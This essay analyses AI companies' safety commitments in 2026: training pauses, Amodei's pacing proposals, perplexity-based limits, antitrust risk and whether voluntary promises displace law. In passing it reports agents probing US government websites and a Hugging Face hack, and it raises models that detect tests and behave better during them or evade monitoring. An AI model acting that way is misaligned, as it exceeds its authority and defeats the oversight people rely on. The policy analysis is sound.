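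Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum requirements that apply whatever a company has promised. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address but lets the company decide how demanding to be on each. If the law required every large developer to test for loss of control before using a new model internally, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by deleting that test from its framework.

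## Costly restraint: promises to slow down or stop

A promise to slow down requires a bigger sacrifice from an AI company than a promise to test models or publish reports. Outside testing costs money, but it doesn't help rivals catch up. A company that delays its next model by six weeks loses ground immediately, and if it was three months ahead, it loses nearly half its lead. The delay lowers the risk of disaster for everyone, including the rivals that kept going.

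Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union twice promised restraint without signing anything during the Cold War and its aftermath. The first promise collapsed within three years, but both sides largely kept the second.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing unless the United States and Britain continued. Both kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for one year if the Soviet Union did the same, starting on 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer.

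All three countries tested heavily before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

The moratorium consisted only of separate public statements, which grew weaker. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

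On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while it was still negotiating in Geneva. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

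Whether the Soviet Union broke its word is debatable. It had promised to refrain only as long as the Western powers did, and it pointed out that France was a member of NATO. Twenty months earlier, the United States had also declared itself free to test. Each government had worded its own promise, so there was no common text to settle the question.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons in total. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. A month earlier, a failed coup in Moscow had made American officials worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Negotiating a treaty would have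 taken years, but a small group of officials prepared the announcement in about three weeks.

Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but most of his own did not depend on its answer. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar promises and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the promises for Russia and extended them.

By May 1992 Russia had withdrawn the short-range warheads from the other former Soviet republics. The United States completed its withdrawals that summer and dismantled its last nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia also reported large reductions, and Western estimates of its short-range arsenal fell from at least 12,000 warheads in 1991 to roughly 2,000. However, the initiatives did not provide for inspections or require either side to publish figures, and American officials have long doubted that Russia destroyed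 every ground-launched warhead it had promised to.

### Why one lasted longer

The moratorium was easier to check, so better verification can't explain the difference. Instruments on other continents could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, although small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Nobody outside Russia could count the warheads in its storage sites.

What the two sides gave up matters more. In 1958 both were still developing new warheads, and whoever resumed testing first could gain a technical advantage. By 1991 many of the short-range weapons had lost their purpose. Germany had reunited, so American artillery shells in western Germany could hit little except German territory, and the Soviet government feared losing control of its own warheads. The 1991 initiatives were probably shallower, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, because each side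 wanted to give up much of what it promised to.

A government that has kept its test site ready can end a testing moratorium in days, but it needs years to replace thousands of dismantled warheads. Under the initiatives, that delay gave the other side time to respond. Reversal was still possible, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was again stationing short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after removing them.

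A pause in AI training is more like the test moratorium. The paused work is valuable to both sides, and a company can resume it whenever it likes. Other developers may not have agreed to stop, just as France had not. A training run is also harder to detect than an atmospheric explosion, because from outside a data centre it looks much like any other heavy use of the same processors.

### Amodei's plan

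In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. Second, he was alarmed by the hack of Hugging Face and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

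Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
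2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps require someone else to agree. The third has progressed a little, since Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

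In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes "pacing" from a pause because it means choosing a speed instead of stopping, but complains that nobody knows how it would work. The general idea is much easier to support than it is to define pacing or defend a particular mechanism.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered some mechanisms in the form of five principles for a US law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

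1. Risk assessments. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators. The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
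5. Pacing the frontier. Models above certain levels of capability may not go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, according to the passages in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Ball's proposal, by contrast, would give legal protection to companies that comply.

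Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of promise, but it depends entirely on the company's beliefs, and he names no test result that would change them.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

The most widely reported step was a delay of at least six weeks, but news reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) wrote that it had both paused a release and delayed training.

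Anthropic's six-week delay applied to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model" from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some readers may have taken this for a launch delay because Amodei also mentions pausing model launches, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists as a separate voluntary practice. A model that starts training later will probably also be released later.

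Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the training because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, not because of an incident. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). The safety policy Anthropic adopted in February does not require it to delay in a close race with a careless rival, so the company may have done more than it had promised.

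Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, as Nolan reports. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. It will also try a short version of the proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, according to the terms quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The period could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

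#### How much time these steps buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters less if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

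The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

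Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other, and nobody has been able to test such a model on events like these. But even the longer delay, 126 days, is much shorter than the one or two years Amodei hoped for. Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in fog near a precipice. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

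Small steps may still matter if other companies copy them. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is true, restraint can help a company recruit, which partly makes up for the time it loses. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by leading the race itself.

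### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice in 2026. The first time was in July, after the Hugging Face hack, and Kahn (2026) reported in August that the company had given details of a two-week pause. In September, it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged (Condon).

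Stopping a training run in progress may be more disruptive than delaying the next one. But both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when continuing would also have hurt OpenAI. They are better evidence of how the company reacts to trouble than of whether it would keep a promise to hold back when nothing had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

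### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

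Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reasoning for the limits. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could therefore loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and they think every frontier company should be willing to promise the same.

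This is more ambitious than a six-week delay, since it could hold back the most capable models for years. But it requires nothing until other companies agree on what to measure and where to set the limits.

#### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure earlier in November. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

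loss = the average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to go below certain perplexity values until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

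Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He also acknowledged several weaknesses, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

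On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives three objections.

Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

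Companies could also cheat cheaply by training a model in a way that raises its loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues raise the possibility of a very capable model that never uses the letter "z". It would give a probability near zero to every word containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be high, but it could still write software or plan an attack.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would combine Amodei's waiting period with tracking of loss and of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

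The examples from OpenAI's own models are strong evidence against using loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Larsen and colleagues also favour perplexity limits as one part of a larger system, and consider them harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

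Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning also applies to Anthropic's own delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using its processors for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Moving staff away from reinforcement learning makes this less likely, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

### What each step gives up

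The table compares the steps. Some of the entries, especially on verification, are judgments.

| Step | What it costs | Who can verify it | Conditional on rivals? | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on one model | Staff, and evaluators who can see training schedules | No | Anthropic starts training |
| Anthropic's staff moves | The work of well over 100 people on more capable models | Staff and evaluators | No | Managers move people back, which takes time |
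| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without the newest model's help in making later models more capable | Evaluators who can see how staff use the model | No | Anthropic ends the experiment |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy, and the risk of unwelcome findings | The evaluators themselves | No | Anthropic withdraws access, which the evaluators could reveal |
| OpenAI's September pause | Lost training time | OpenAI's staff | No | OpenAI decides that its safeguards are good enough |
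| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nothing yet, possibly years later | Nobody until companies agree on measures | Yes | Companies loosen the limits as safeguards improve |

The staff moves may be the most underrated of these steps. Moving senior researchers reduces a company's capacity to make models more capable, which delaying one training run does not. It is also harder to reverse, because people build new teams and projects. Embedded evaluators are valuable because, as outsiders, they can check whether the company has taken some of the other steps. They would do this best if their contracts let them publish without the company's approval.

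Anthropic's pretraining delay was already under way when Amodei announced it, so it was more a decision than a promise. The promise is to extend the delay if safety hasn't improved enough by January, which Anthropic will judge itself. If Anthropic starts training on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set in November to tell whether it met or lowered that standard.

### Why Anthropic's shares rose

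Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days when Amodei announced the delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45.

On a favourable reading, investors think restraint makes the company more valuable. Better security makes model theft less likely, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and researchers or make future regulation less strict. A company that slows down would then recover part of what it gives up, and its rivals would have less reason to fear doing the same.

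Investors may instead have expected the delay to cost very little. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and would lose only the extra income from the next one. In August it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn). If the next model added a fifth to that, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion, which is small beside a rise of almost 16 percent in the value of one of the world's largest companies. If so, the rise would show that the announcement was good publicity, not that investors would accept a real sacrifice.

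The price alone doesn't show which of these readings is right. Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have been buying for that reason. The rise is still evidence against the claim that shareholders will punish any delay. Their reaction would be more informative if Anthropic extended the delay while a competitor took the lead.

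### Competition law and agreements to slow down

The more a promise depends on rivals, the more likely it is to conflict with competition law. Under the Sherman Act, US courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September make this kind of argument.

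Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make exceptions.

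Agreements to slow technical progress can also be illegal. In 1969 the US government sued the main carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than protect it. A regulator could leave them alone for that reason, but no company can be sure a court would accept the argument.

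A company takes much less antitrust risk by slowing down on its own than by publicly offering to slow down if others do. Anthropic can delay its own model without anyone's permission, and a rival may independently decide to do the same. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the truck rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. The commission treated the invitation itself as illegal, although it did not allege that the competitor had accepted. Offering to delay a dangerous model is very different from inviting a competitor to raise prices, but a cautious lawyer would notice that both invite competitors to coordinate.

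Conditional promises are easier for companies to make, but unconditional ones carry the least legal risk. The wording of Pachocki's proposal may reduce that risk. In Kaplan's summary, companies would "individually" use the measure and each adopt the common limits, which looks less like a contract between rivals. However, a court could still infer an agreement if the companies had discussed the limits privately beforehand.

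Companies have several safer ways to cooperate. They can lobby together for a law, and US courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. They can write common safety standards through an open process, as many industries do, as long as they don't use the standards to disguise an agreement on release dates. Evaluators could check each company's conduct and report only whether it had kept its commitment, so rivals would not have to exchange their training plans.

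An agreement on how fast companies develop AI would probably need the government's help, as Amodei acknowledged when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Congress could pass an exemption from competition law. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against competition claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Trump has shown little interest in helping companies slow down. After his talks with Xi in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon).

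## Symbolic commitments: when a promise takes the place of a constraint

A symbolic commitment improves a company's standing without changing its conduct. Governments and customers may treat the company as more responsible, while its engineers train, test and release models as they would have anyway. By contrast, a company that delays a training run to keep a commitment gives something up, even if its share price rises.

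Sometimes the company is only promising what it already does. In other cases it adopts a policy that conflicts with its daily work and carries on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect a proper school or hospital to have them, and an organisation without them could lose funding and respect. But these procedures often get in the way of the work, so managers let staff work as they did before and avoid close inspections, which would reveal the gap between policy and practice.

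James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured such a gap in 2001. They studied large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors usually welcome these announcements, and outsiders can later check how many shares a company bought. Some companies never carried out their plans, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board.

Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. A safety team may write a careful policy that the people who schedule releases never read. A company can also follow its policy exactly without making the public safer, for example if it runs every test it promised but its models recognise the tests and behave better during them. That promise isn't symbolic, because it changed what the company does.

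### Signs of a symbolic commitment

Outsiders rarely see a company's daily work, so they have to look for indirect signs:

- The main verbs are vague, such as "prioritize" or "work toward", and almost any conduct would satisfy them.
- There is no deadline, so the company can never be late.
- The text names nobody who receives the result and has to act on it.
- The company grades itself, or chooses the standard that others use to grade it.
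- The company has no record of a decision that followed the promise and went against its own interest.

Critics noticed some of these signs in the White House commitments within days. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". She also pointed to recent cuts in their trust and safety teams. Staff numbers are useful evidence of decoupling because they are more closely tied to daily work than a policy's wording.

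The first four signs concern the text, so a good lawyer could easily remove them all without changing how anyone in the company works. A company with a vague policy may also test its models very carefully. The last sign is harder to fake, but it can mislead too. A company may never have faced such a decision because its models have never come near a danger threshold, or it may have delayed a model without telling anyone.

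### The argument that voluntary promises do net harm

A promise that changes nothing might seem harmless. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, defended voluntary promises during the Paris summit of February 2025, but one reader replied that they might be counter-productive because they could lull people into a false sense of safety. The full argument has four premises:

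1. Voluntary promises require little of the companies that make them.
2. The public takes them for real control.
3. This weakens the demand for law.
4. The law that people would otherwise have obtained would have been better than the promises.

Even if all four are true, the harm depends on how much less likely the law becomes. Let V be the value of the law to the public and v the value of the promise. Let p be the chance of the law without the promise, and q the chance with it. If the law would replace the promise, the public can expect pV without the promise and qV + (1 − q)v with it. The promise does net harm when

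(p − q)V > (1 − q)v

Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public, the promise is worth 10, and the law would have a 30 percent chance of passing without the promise. The promise then does net harm only if it reduces that chance below about 22 percent. If the chance without the promise was under 10 percent, the promise can't do net harm, because the public gains more from it than it could lose. But a purely symbolic promise is worth nothing, so any reduction in the chance of a useful law is a net loss.

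### Do the promises require little?

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 fits the first premise fairly well. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it is one page long, carries no penalties, and shares two of its points, internal controls against hacking and outside auditors, with state and federal draft rules. It is more demanding in one respect, since Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the controls have to cover training as well as deployment, so a company can't wait until just before a release to check for danger.

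The premise is less convincing for the earlier texts. On paper, the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is demanding. The low scores Wang and colleagues gave companies on the White House promises also suggest that those promises went beyond existing practice, although poor disclosure explains some of the lost points.

### Does the public take promises for control?

Polls give little sign that Americans accept promises in place of constraints. According to Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, most people supported the White House commitments in August 2023 but thought they should be more than voluntary. Many trusted neither the companies to develop AI responsibly nor the federal government to regulate it. But respondents also thought the commitments made a good future with AI more likely, so the promises may have reassured them somewhat.

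*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025. Asked to rate the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems on a ten-point scale, 78 percent chose 6 or more, and 48 percent chose 10. The survey also asked whom people would trust most to manage such systems. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring was associated with about 9 percent lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", and about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. The people who most want oversight therefore seem less inclined to leave it to companies.

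Distrust was also common in a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. About 80 percent wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. The question about the companies' proposals concerned laws, though, and people may judge a voluntary promise differently.

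None of these surveys tests the premise directly. In a better study, researchers would tell a random half of the respondents about the Joint Commitment and then ask all of them how well AI companies are being controlled. They would also include legislators and their staff, because a promise can delay a law by reassuring a few dozen of them, even if most voters remain sceptical.

### Do promises weaken the demand for law?

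The third premise has the best research behind it, although most of that research is about pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a contest between companies and consumers who want them regulated. Consumers have to spend time and money to organise and lobby, and companies can discourage them by voluntarily reducing pollution first, which leaves less to gain from a campaign. Companies therefore keep consumers out of politics by making them better off, whereas in standard models of competition a company keeps out a rival by making entry less rewarding.

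Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers, and a campaign certain to win it would cost them 40, leaving a net gain of 60. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 60, the campaign would add only 40, which is what it costs, so consumers have no reason to start it. They are as well off as if they had campaigned, and the companies avoid the strict law.

Pre-emption does no harm in this example because consumers know what the voluntary protection is worth. If they believe that a promise worth 5 is worth 60, they still don't campaign, and they lose 55. The third premise is therefore much more worrying if the second is also true.

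Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's data on toxic emissions suggest that companies respond to the threat of regulation, but not that these responses then made regulation less likely.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested that step with experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The study of voters covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks, according to Dana and Nadler in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

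Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that by regulating themselves, companies can suggest to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. The result for officials is especially relevant to AI, because governments have helped to arrange most of the main promises. But no AI commitment covers the whole industry, so the effect might be weaker than it was for an industry-wide programme. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Joint Commitment, for example, nor did any Chinese developer. People's attitudes in an experiment may also be a poor guide to what legislators do under pressure from voters and lobbyists.

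Another model, by Egorov and Harstad (2017), includes boycotts as well as laws. In it, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules. Campaigning and self-regulation then help companies and harm activists. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit. By this logic, a promise is more likely to displace a law where officials are ready to write one than where they have no plans to act.

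#### What happened in Congress and California

The Joint Commitment can't have caused the deadlock in Congress, because Congress had no such plans before the accord. On 15 September 2026, two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The same day, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington.

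The signing may still have made the deadlock more comfortable for politicians who don't want to legislate, because they can now say that the companies have agreed to act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. But a week later, Democrats were still demanding answers about the administration's secret framework for reviewing models, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

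California fits the premise less well. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but legislators tried again, and the state enacted a law in 2025. The companies' promises clearly didn't end the demand for a law there, although the 2025 law is softer than SB 1047.

The environmental experiments make pre-emption plausible, but there is little direct evidence that promises have prevented an AI law. The third premise would be much stronger if several legislators had recorded the Joint Commitment as their reason for withdrawing support for a bill.

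### Would the law have been better?

The last premise assumes that a law could have passed without the promise. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier research had treated these agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead turn to weak agreements because political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. The promise is then a result of the missing law, not its cause. This explanation fits Congress in 2026 rather well, but political opposition can fade, and a promise that was once better than nothing could become an excuse for inaction.

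Laws can also be flawed. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. A full review can take more than four or five years, and the delays have held up clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. If a 2023 law had required the quick tests of biological knowledge then in use, it would have become outdated, because Anthropic's models soon passed most of them. Even California's 2025 law defined an incident in a way that turned out to exclude the Hugging Face hack.

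Dana and Nadler say that letting private rules displace public ones may have benefits, because self-regulation can reduce transaction costs. But they warn that these benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort. A symbolic promise is by definition made without that effort, so it would not bring these benefits.

The fourth premise is most convincing for simple duties that don't depend on the latest testing methods, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving inspectors access. Legislators could have written these duties into law in 2023 without knowing how models would develop. The premise is weaker for detailed technical standards, where a mistake in a statute may last for years.

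### How voluntary practice can become law

Wildeford defends voluntary promises mainly as an early stage of regulation. Companies first write their own policies. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, and companies work out how to meet them. If the practices work but too few companies follow them, legislators can make them compulsory and add further requirements. Trying a rule voluntarily also provides evidence of whether it is workable before it becomes law.

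His example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made formal rules. But Congress required pilots to have licences and aircraft to have certificates as early as 1926, when commercial flying in the United States was still very small. Many in the industry had asked for the law because they thought passengers wouldn't trust flying without it.

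Crew training fits Wildeford's argument better. In 1978 a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel and crashed in Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. The other crew members had noticed that fuel was running low but hadn't pressed the point firmly enough. In 1981 United began training its crews to speak up and share decisions, and other airlines followed. The regulator made such training compulsory for airlines in the 1990s. The requirement grew out of voluntary practice, but this took more than a decade, which is a very long time in AI.

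Courts can turn a practice into a legal standard without new legislation. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that a safety practice can become the benchmark for reasonable care once it is common and experts support it. If most developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons before each release, a developer that skips the test could have trouble defending itself in court after an attack.

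This might allow an industry to set a low standard for itself, but US courts don't have to accept common practice as good enough. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

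#### The Center for AI Safety and Wildeford

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, takes a less favourable view in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, written just after the Seoul summit. It accepts that safety frameworks are useful as one layer of protection among several, but argues that companies can violate them without serious repercussions and that the pursuit of profit will erode them. It also says campaigners are getting less and less from pushing for frameworks and should put more effort into binding rules, for example on the companies that design and rent out AI chips.

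Wildeford also wants voluntary promises to develop into binding rules, and he worries about competition and "safety washing". The two sides disagree mainly about how much the promises achieve in the meantime. A reader of the Center's newsletter, who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries, objected that breaking them isn't so easy, because the teams and procedures that large organisations build around a promise are hard to dismantle. The reader also thought that dismissing each promise as soon as a company makes it gives companies less reason to make the next one.

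Neither side says what would change its mind, but their arguments suggest some tests. The Center's view would be weaker if a company suffered serious consequences for breaking a promise, as OpenAI might if California wins its case over what the company told the public about its safeguards. The Center's claim about diminishing returns already looks doubtful, because legislators in California and elsewhere later built laws around safety frameworks.

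Wildeford's view depends on practice turning into law fairly quickly. More than three years after the White House commitments, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, which counts against his view at the federal level. He anticipated this problem, writing that AI might move too fast for the usual path from practice to law and that some failures could be too severe for anyone to learn from.

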